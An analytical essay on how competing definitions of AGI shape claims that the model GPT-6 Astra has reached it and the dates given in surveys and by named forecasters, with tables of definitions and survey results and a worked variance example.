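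Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue against the idea of a threshold in their 2025 essay "AGI Is Not a Milestone". They contrast AGI with the atomic bomb, whose first test was an obvious success and which changed what countries could do almost at once. A system that crossed some line of general ability would cause no such sudden change, because its effects would depend on how businesses and public services adopted it, which they expect to take decades. Businesses and governments would therefore have nothing in particular to do right after a company announced that it had built AGI. OpenAI's old contract with Microsoft was an exception, but only because the two companies had specified in it what would follow from a declaration.

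Borhane Blili-Hamelin and colleagues, also in 2025, urged researchers to stop treating AGI as their guiding goal. They argue that the term creates an illusion of agreement among people who want different things. They also say it lets developers put off deciding which tasks a system should do and whom it should serve, because "general" seems to cover everything. They would prefer several specific goals and a larger role for the people the technology will affect. The AI Now Institute adds that the term became central to AI companies' marketing.

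A specific goal is easier to check. A hospital that wants to miss fewer tumours can measure whether it does without deciding what intelligence is. But the term AGI still has meaning even when it is used in marketing, and some questions are about breadth. A government planning for unemployment needs to know whether displaced workers could move to jobs that machines can't yet do. Meeting separate targets for fifty tasks wouldn't show whether one system could soon learn another.

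AGI could be real even if it has no exact starting point. In *Did AGI Arrive Yesterday?* (2026), the education blogger Bauschard observes that the smartphone era began with a phone that lacked many of today's features, and that the internet era began long before billions of people were online. Similarly, some men are plainly bald, even though nobody can say exactly how many hairs a man must lose to become bald. A pocket calculator is plainly not an AGI, and a machine that could learn any human job as fast as a person, and keep doing it, plainly would be. If a law needs an exact line, legislators can draw one, as they do when they set the voting age at 18, without believing that people suddenly mature on that birthday.

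This answers part of Narayanan and Kapoor's argument, since a gradual change can still be a large one. It is a weaker answer to Blili-Hamelin and colleagues, because people who disagree about AGI aren't all judging the same thing, as two people arguing over whether a man is bald would be. Agüera y Arcas considers the range of tasks a system can attempt, Bach considers how much text it needed to learn from, and the standard in OpenAI's charter is paid work. Astra can clearly qualify on one measure and fall far short on another, so the blurred boundary isn't the only problem.

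It also means the argument is unlikely to end by itself, because a much better model that had also read the whole internet would satisfy Brockman and still disappoint Bach. 虎嗅网's article, by contrast, takes the disagreement about Astra as a sign that AGI hasn't arrived, because it expects that really crossing the line would silence the doubters.

### What a claim has to state

Aguilera Briones offers a way to make such claims easier to judge. His framework doesn't choose a definition. It checks whether a definition is clear enough for independent people to apply, and who controls it. Put as questions, the checks are:

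- **Test:** What result would show that the system had failed?
- **Breadth:** Which range of tasks counts, and did someone fix it before seeing the results?
- **Autonomy:** Is it enough to do well when a person gives instructions, or must the system choose its own goals?
- **Comparison:** Which people, or what other standard, does it have to match?
- **Stability:** Can anyone move the threshold after the results are in?
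- **Authority:** Who wrote the definition, who profits from the verdict, who certifies it, and who can appeal or revise it?

He tries the framework on a typical claim, that present systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many mental tasks. The word "many" lets the speaker pick the tasks, so the claim is less demanding than "well-educated adult" makes it sound. He finds that it succeeds only under a definition based on performance at chosen tasks. It fails under definitions based on levels of general ability, psychological profiles or learning, and the result is inconclusive under the economic definition. He did all the scoring himself, using sources from 2024 and 2025. Astra's results could therefore change some of the verdicts, but the questions don't depend on any particular model.

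Huang answers none of these questions in his post. He could have made a testable claim, such as that GPT-6 Astra, with the harness that OpenAI sells to customers, can do at least 90% of a fixed list of computer-based jobs as well as the median worker in each, for three months, with no more supervision than a new employee gets. An independent panel would pick the tasks and publish the results. People could still object that this isn't what they mean by AGI, but they would know what Huang meant and could find out whether he was right.

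The table sets the September version of Astra against the main definitions.

| Definition | What we know about Astra | What we don't know |
|---|---|---|
| Open-ended ability with language (Agüera y Arcas and Norvig) | It qualifies, as earlier language models did | Nothing that would change the verdict |
| Almost all human mental tasks (Chen, Belkin, Bergen and Danks) | It does well on many short tasks | How it does on tasks that take people weeks or months |
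| Any human skill, learned as efficiently as a human learns it (ARC Prize) | With its reasoning kept between moves, it learned unfamiliar games in fewer moves than the median successful player | Whether it learns jobs or open-ended research as efficiently, and whether the skills last |
| Most economically valuable work (OpenAI's charter) | It scored 59.3% and 41.4% on two tests of office work, and can't do manual work without a robot | What share of paid work it could do without help |
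| A well-educated adult's abilities (Hendrycks and colleagues) | It is very strong at mathematics | Its full profile, especially long-term memory |
| Human level in ten faculties (Burnell and colleagues) | It is strong at problem solving | Where it ranks among a representative sample of adults in each faculty |
| "Powerful AI" (Amodei) | It can use a computer and solve research-level mathematics problems | Whether it surpasses Nobel Prize winners in most fields and can work alone for weeks |
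| Eight of ten tasks (Marcus and Brundage) | It has a good claim to the video game task and some evidence for the mathematics task | How many of the ten a judge would accept |
| Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence (Goldfeder and colleagues) | It adapts quickly to small games | Whether it can surpass people at any task they can do, and how fast |
| Whole brain emulation (Sandberg and Bostrom) | It isn't a copy of a brain | Nothing relevant, though an AGI needn't be a copy |

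## How the definition changes the forecast

Whether Astra counts as AGI depends on the definition, and so does the date predicted by people who think AGI is still to come. Their forecasts combine how fast they expect AI to improve with what they think it must be able to do, and changing only that requirement can move the date by decades. The clearest evidence comes from surveys that asked similar people almost the same question in different words.

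### Every task and every occupation

The research group AI Impacts surveyed AI researchers in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024, with Katja Grace leading all four rounds. One question is about "high-level machine intelligence", which *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) defines as the point when unaided machines can accomplish "every task better and more cheaply than human workers". Another is about "full automation of labor", the point when machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply. Both questions are about what will be feasible, whether or not anyone adopts it.

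The table gives the year by which the combined forecast reached a 50% chance.

| Survey | Every task | Every occupation | Gap in years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2138 | 77 |
| 2022 | 2059 | 2164 | 105 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 |
| 2024 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 |

The forecast date for machines doing every occupation should be the same as the date for every task, or earlier. An occupation consists of tasks, so machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than people should be able to do every occupation too. This includes deciding which tasks to do and in what order, since that is also a task.

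Different people answered the two questions, so nobody had to contradict themselves to produce this result. The questions also came with different preparation. According to *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), the 774 people who answered the question about occupations in 2023 first estimated when machines could fully replace truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and then thought of an occupation that would be among the last to be automated. Someone who has just imagined a robot surgeon will probably give a later date than someone who has only read the word "task", which might bring to mind translating a page. AI Impacts could check this by giving people the same preparation before asking them about tasks.

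The calculation also adds some uncertainty. In its *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023), AI Impacts asked some people for the year by which an event would have a certain probability, and others for its probability by certain years. An analyst then fits a curve to each person's answers and combines the curves. Both steps require judgement, as Adamczewski points out in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (2024). A date as late as 2116 depends heavily on the shape of the curve, because many people give no direct answer about the next century.

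AI Impacts published the 2024 round only in September 2026. According to *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on the Hungarian news site Portfolio, AI Impacts isn't sure why the gap is so large but thinks the definitions and how it asked the questions may contribute. About 10% of the researchers it invited responded, and 1,580 of them remained in the analysis. Employees of the leading AI companies are probably underrepresented, because those companies now publish less in the venues where AI Impacts finds researchers to invite. The answers date from December 2024, when OpenAI announced o3, so they can't reflect later developments.

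### Most jobs, 90% of tasks, 99% of tasks

Surveys can also use the same term with different definitions. Müller and Bostrom's *Future progress in artificial intelligence* (2025) reports a survey from 2012 and 2013 that also asked about "high-level machine intelligence", but required only a machine that could do most human professions at least as well as a typical person. The median respondent gave it an even chance of arriving by some point between 2040 and 2050. By 2024, AI Impacts' respondents expected machines to do everything better and more cheaply than people by about the same date. That is a much bolder forecast, even though the similar dates make it look as if experts hardly changed their minds over the decade.

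In *Forecasting Transformative AI*, Gruetzemacher, Paradice and Lee (2019) varied only the share of paid human tasks that machines would have to be able to do. They surveyed people at three AI conferences in 2018. The median forecast gave an even chance that machines would be able to do 90% of these tasks within 25 years and 99% within 50. Raising the threshold by nine percentage points therefore doubled the forecast time.

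This gap is easier to defend than the one in AI Impacts' surveys, because the last few tasks are probably the hardest. People who expect them to take longer aren't confused by the wording. OpenAI's charter uses the phrase "most economically valuable work", and a reader who takes that to mean nearly all of it might reasonably add 25 years to the forecast.

### Two questions on Metaculus

Metaculus, a website where the public makes forecasts, tries to avoid such misunderstandings with written conditions, called resolution criteria, that decide whether a forecast event has happened. Two of its long-running questions are about AGI.

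The easier one asks about a "weakly general" AI, which means a single system that can:

- pass a typed Turing test of the kind required for the silver Loebner Prize, an award for chatbots
- get at least 90% on a test of Winograd schemas, sentences in which the reader has to work out what a pronoun refers to
- match the 75th percentile of students on the mathematics section of the SAT, an American university entrance exam, from pictures of the pages and with fewer than ten SAT exams in its training data
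- explore all 24 rooms of the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* after less than 100 hours of play

The harder question, about the first "general AI system", requires one system that can:

- pass a two-hour Turing test in which the judges try to catch it out and can send it pictures and sound as well as text
- put together a detailed model car from written instructions, when connected to suitable robotic hardware
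- get at least 75% in every subject, and 90% on average, on a large set of exam questions that Hendrycks and others compiled
- solve 90% of a set of programming problems from job interviews at the first attempt

On 26 July 2026, the median forecast on Metaculus was August 2028 for the weakly general system (about 1,800 forecasters) and October 2032 for the general one (about 1,900). Both figures predate the release of GPT-6 Astra.

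A system has to meet all four criteria, so the date depends on whichever one takes longest. If a forecaster expects robots to be able to assemble the model car in 2032 and the other three criteria to be met by 2028, her answer is 2032. She would give the same answer if she thought the other three had been possible for years. The median for the harder question may therefore reflect expectations about robot dexterity more than expectations about general intelligence.

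The SAT criterion is odder because a model could get full marks and still not qualify. A developer who trains a model on much of the internet has almost certainly included more than ten SAT exams, which would disqualify it. Someone would have to remove the exams from the training data, and companies have little commercial reason to do that. The Loebner contest no longer runs, so someone would also have to organise a substitute. The forecast for 2028 therefore depends partly on whether anyone will do this work, or whether Metaculus will accept something similar instead.

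Requiring several things at once makes the forecast date later, even when none of them is unusual. If a system has an 84% chance of meeting each of four independent criteria by a certain year, its chance of meeting all four is 0.84⁴, or about 50%. The median forecast for meeting all four is therefore the year when each criterion reaches 84%, well after the year when each reaches 50%. The delay is smaller in practice, because a better model is more likely to meet all four.

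These criteria also combine several of the competing definitions. The *Montezuma's Revenge* test limits practice, as Chollet would want, while the exam questions only measure what a system already knows. A system that could learn any game in ten minutes but couldn't fit the wheels on a model car wouldn't meet the harder question's criteria. Being able to do the work of every accountant would not be enough either.

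### Every desk job, or one kind of programmer

The Forecasting Research Institute asks a panel of experts about a much more demanding kind of AGI, a system that is better than a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. In *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026), the institute gives a median date of 2050 for the experts and 2047 for its superforecasters, people with an unusually good record of prediction.

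Those dates apply only if AGI arrives before 2100, which the median expert thought 80% likely. An expert who held both median views would give AGI a 40% chance (half of 80%) of arriving by 2050. Without the condition, her date for a 50% chance would be later than 2050.

The institute's definition leaves out plumbers and roofers, so it covers fewer occupations than AI Impacts' question about all occupations. But a single profession could still delay AGI for years. If machines outdid the best lawyers, architects and programmers but the best tenth of psychotherapists still got better results than machines, the definition would not be met.

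In Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions*, Scott Alexander sets a lower threshold for roughly the same kind of work. He defines AGI as AI intelligent enough to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs, and gives it a 25% chance of arriving by 2027, 50% by 2034 and 75% by 2045. He separately gives even odds that AI would actually be doing half of those jobs less than ten years after that. Someone who defined AGI by its use instead of its ability could therefore accept his reasoning and still forecast a date about a decade later.

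The AI Futures Project, whose members wrote *AI 2027*, avoids some of these problems by forecasting an "automated coder", an AI that could replace the whole programming staff of a company trying to build AGI. This is easier to picture than general intelligence, and it matters because it might speed up the development of everything else. It isn't a definition of AGI, since an automated coder could be very bad at nursing or diplomacy.

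Forecasts of this kind often rely on work by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. METR estimates how long a task can be, measured in a skilled person's time, before a model fails at it more often than not. If one forecaster requires an automated coder to manage tasks that take a month and another requires tasks that take a year, the stricter requirement is 12 times as long, or about 3.6 doublings. In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead estimate that the task length doubles every 4 to 4.5 months. With a doubling time of four months, the stricter requirement adds 14 months to the forecast. With seven months, roughly METR's figure for 2019 to 2025, it adds 25. The choice of threshold therefore changes the date less for forecasters who expect AI to improve faster.

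### Named forecasters

Individual forecasts are harder to compare than survey answers, because each person chooses what to forecast.

| Forecaster | What would count | Date | When stated |
|---|---|---|---|
| François Chollet | People can no longer find problems that humans can do and AI can't | About 2030 | August 2025 |
| Andrej Karpathy | An agent that one could use like an employee or an intern | About 2035 | October 2025 |
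| Ilya Sutskever | A system that learns as well as a person and then becomes superhuman | 2030 to 2045 | November 2025 |
| Greg Brockman | An uneven system that can do almost any intellectual task on a computer | By about 2028 | Spring 2026 |
| Greg Brockman | No definition given | Already here | September 2026 |
| François Chollet | No new definition given | Earlier than he had thought | September 2026 |
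| Scott Alexander | AI that could do 90% of knowledge-work jobs | 2034 | Undated |

The forecasts of Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, and Brockman may be compatible even though they are seven years apart. Willison (2025), in *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*, quotes Karpathy as saying that nobody can tell a model something and expect it to remember, one of the problems he thought would take a decade to fix. Brockman's description of AGI, in R&D World's *OpenAI says 70% to AGI*, doesn't mention memory. A model that did almost any computer task in 2028 but forgot every correction overnight would make Brockman right without contradicting Karpathy's forecast. Sutskever told Patel that he expected his system in 5 to 20 years, and his definition is closer to Karpathy's because both require learning on the job.

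Chollet, by contrast, has kept much the same definition of intelligence since 2019 but has still changed his forecast. In August 2025 he cut it from ten years to five after models began to adapt to new problems during a test, according to eWeek's *AI Skeptic Slashes AGI Timeline to 5 Years*. After Astra's results on ARC-AGI-3, he said that progress was twice as fast as he had foreseen and moved his forecast earlier again, according to Pixel Magazine's *GPT-6 Astra baralha benchmarks, mas acelera previsão de AGI* (2026). That article summarizes one in The Decoder and does not give the new year he predicted.

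### How much of the spread comes from definitions

A made-up example shows how to measure the effect. Suppose a group of forecasters is split equally between two definitions. Those who use the easier one expect AGI in 2029 on average, and those who use the harder one expect it in 2041. Within each half, the dates have a standard deviation of 4 years, a measure of how far they typically lie from the average. The variance is the square of the standard deviation, and it has the convenient property that its parts add up:

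$$\text{total variance} = \text{average variance within definitions} + \text{variance between their averages}$$

The whole group's average is 2035, and each definition's average is 6 years away from it. The variance between definitions is therefore 6², or 36, and the variance within them is 4², or 16. The total is 52, so the choice of definition accounts for 36 ÷ 52, or 69%, of the variance.

That percentage slightly overstates the effect. If everyone adopted the same definition, the standard deviation would fall from about 7.2 years to 4, a drop of 45%. The example also assumes that people choose their definitions independently of their views about progress. But someone who believes that AI is advancing quickly may be more willing to accept an easy definition, so we couldn't fully separate the two effects in real forecasts even if every forecaster stated their definition.

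The AI safety researcher Geoffrey Irving has pointed out that ambiguity about AGI grows as AGI gets nearer. A driver who leaves Edinburgh for London can give a useful arrival time without specifying whether she means the northern suburbs or Trafalgar Square. Once she reaches the suburbs, her arrival time depends almost entirely on which she means. Suppose AGI is distant, and the forecast dates within each definition have a standard deviation of 12 years, with differences between definitions accounting for 20% of the total variance. If the standard deviation fell to 2 years and the gap between the definitions stayed the same, those differences would account for 90%.

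AI Impacts' surveys fit this pattern loosely. Between 2016 and 2024, the gap between the two dates fell from 77 years to 56, but the expected wait for machines that can do every task fell faster, from 45 years to 18. The gap therefore grew from 1.7 times the wait to 3.1 times. Irving's point would be much weaker if AI improved fast enough to meet the harder definitions soon after the easier ones, as in the calculation about the automated coder.

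### Definitions that move or go missing

A forecaster can also change the definition after seeing the results. In the spring, Brockman predicted AGI within a couple of years, and in September he declared that it had arrived. Either progress was faster than he predicted or he had relaxed his standard, and we can't tell which because he offered no test in September.

Tech Trenches' *OpenAI Changed the AGI Deal. Then Declared the Era* criticizes OpenAI for launching Astra without publishing its score on GDPval, the company's own test of professional tasks and the closest it has to a measure of AGI as its charter defines it. Pixel Magazine reports that on Artificial Analysis's version of the test, Astra's rating was about 80 points below its predecessor's. On the usual scale for such ratings, that gap means the older model would win about 61% of direct comparisons. A forecaster who had committed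 in advance to using this test would have had to report a decline, though the result doesn't show that Astra is worse at paid work in general.

Sceptics can also change what counts as AGI. Chollet said in August 2025 that we don't have AGI as long as people can come up with problems that humans can solve and AI can't. By that criterion, when AGI arrives depends partly on how hard people look for such problems, and ARC Prize employs people to look for them. In his favour, Chollet said when ARC-AGI-3 came out that any rapid rise in its scores would be real progress towards AGI, according to Semafor. He changed his forecast when the scores rose.

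A definition fixed in advance can still be a poor one. Forrester predicted that the first stage of AGI would arrive between 2026 and 2030, and now says the prediction is coming true. But it defined that stage as a system that works within a specific domain under close supervision, which most people who use the term "AGI" would call narrow AI.

Other forecasts omit the definition, or people leave it out when they repeat the forecast. Quoting AI Impacts' 2047 date without its 2116 date leaves out the survey's most surprising result. Willison, for example, had accepted 2025 as "the year of agents" only a day before he heard Karpathy claim that agents would take a decade. He then realised that Karpathy meant something like a human employee, while he meant a model that is good at running software tools in a loop. Once the definitions were stated, he could agree with Karpathy and keep his own view.

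### Disagreement with the definition fixed

If definitions were the whole problem, people who were given the same one would agree. They don't. In October 2026 the publication Cybernews polled 103 researchers and defined AGI for them as a system that can do a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person, including tasks unlike those it was trained for. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports the answers:

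| When AGI will exist | Share of researchers |
|---|---|
| It exists already | 22.3% |
| Within two years | 24.3% |
| In three to five years | 19.4% |
| Never | 3.9% |

The remaining 30% or so expected it later or gave some other answer. The poll was small, and "a wide range" can be interpreted in different ways. Alliancy's *L'IA menace-t-elle l'humanité ?* takes the number who think AGI already exists as a sign that researchers still disagree about the definition. That disagreement may explain part of the spread, but the same researchers also disagreed about the technology. Just over half thought AGI would need a fundamental breakthrough, while 19.4% thought current methods were enough.

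A question with almost no ambiguity gives better evidence. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) describes a 2025 survey in which the Forecasting Research Institute's experts estimated the chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize Problem by 2040. These are famous mathematical problems with a prize of a million dollars each, and mathematicians have strict procedures for accepting a solution. One quarter of the experts gave a likelihood of 81%, and another quarter gave only 30%. They can't have been arguing about the meaning of "general". (The Navier–Stokes problem is one of the set, so OpenAI's proposed solution could settle the question 14 years early.)

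The bet between Marcus and Brundage also fixes the terms, so any difference in their forecasts can't come from the definition. Before Astra's release, Marcus wrote in *OpenAI’s amazing — but vastly oversold — new model Astra* that he would be surprised if it managed even five of the ten tasks. By the time Huang declared that AGI had arrived, Marcus thought Astra might meet one or two, according to Diario TI's *Jensen Huang afirma que Astra de OpenAI marca la llegada*. His doubts are about AI's progress. Developers can generate endless mathematics problems and check the answers automatically, but he argues that they can't do this for a military strategy or most of the open-ended world.

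The older surveys show the same kind of disagreement. In 2023, AI Impacts observed that people who answered the same question "disagreed a lot". Gruetzemacher and colleagues found that people at a conference on human-level AI gave earlier dates than people at the other two conferences, although everyone had the same definitions. The AI Impacts forecast for all tasks moved by 19 years between 2016 and 2024, which can't be due to a new definition because the wording stayed almost the same. Some of the change may come from who answered, because the later surveys drew on more conferences.

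People also disagree about how fast AI is improving now. After about 11 weeks with Anthropic's internal data, METR estimated that the company was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, as Chan and Huamani report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*. METR thought much of the increase came from AI's help with the research, and that Anthropic's public risk report understated the acceleration. Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, agreed with many of METR's conclusions but said it was hard to know exactly how much AI was speeding up the work.

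Alexander says one of the largest gaps in his forecast is what happens to progress as AI systems do more of the research. It might accelerate sharply, or it might stall because the researchers, human or AI, run out of computers to test their ideas on. He expects a shortage of computing power around 2028, and also lists the possibility that AI systems' notes can't make up for their lack of lasting memory. Two people could share his definition of AGI, which sets the threshold at 90% of knowledge-work jobs, and still forecast it for 2027 and after 2045 respectively because they disagree about these questions.
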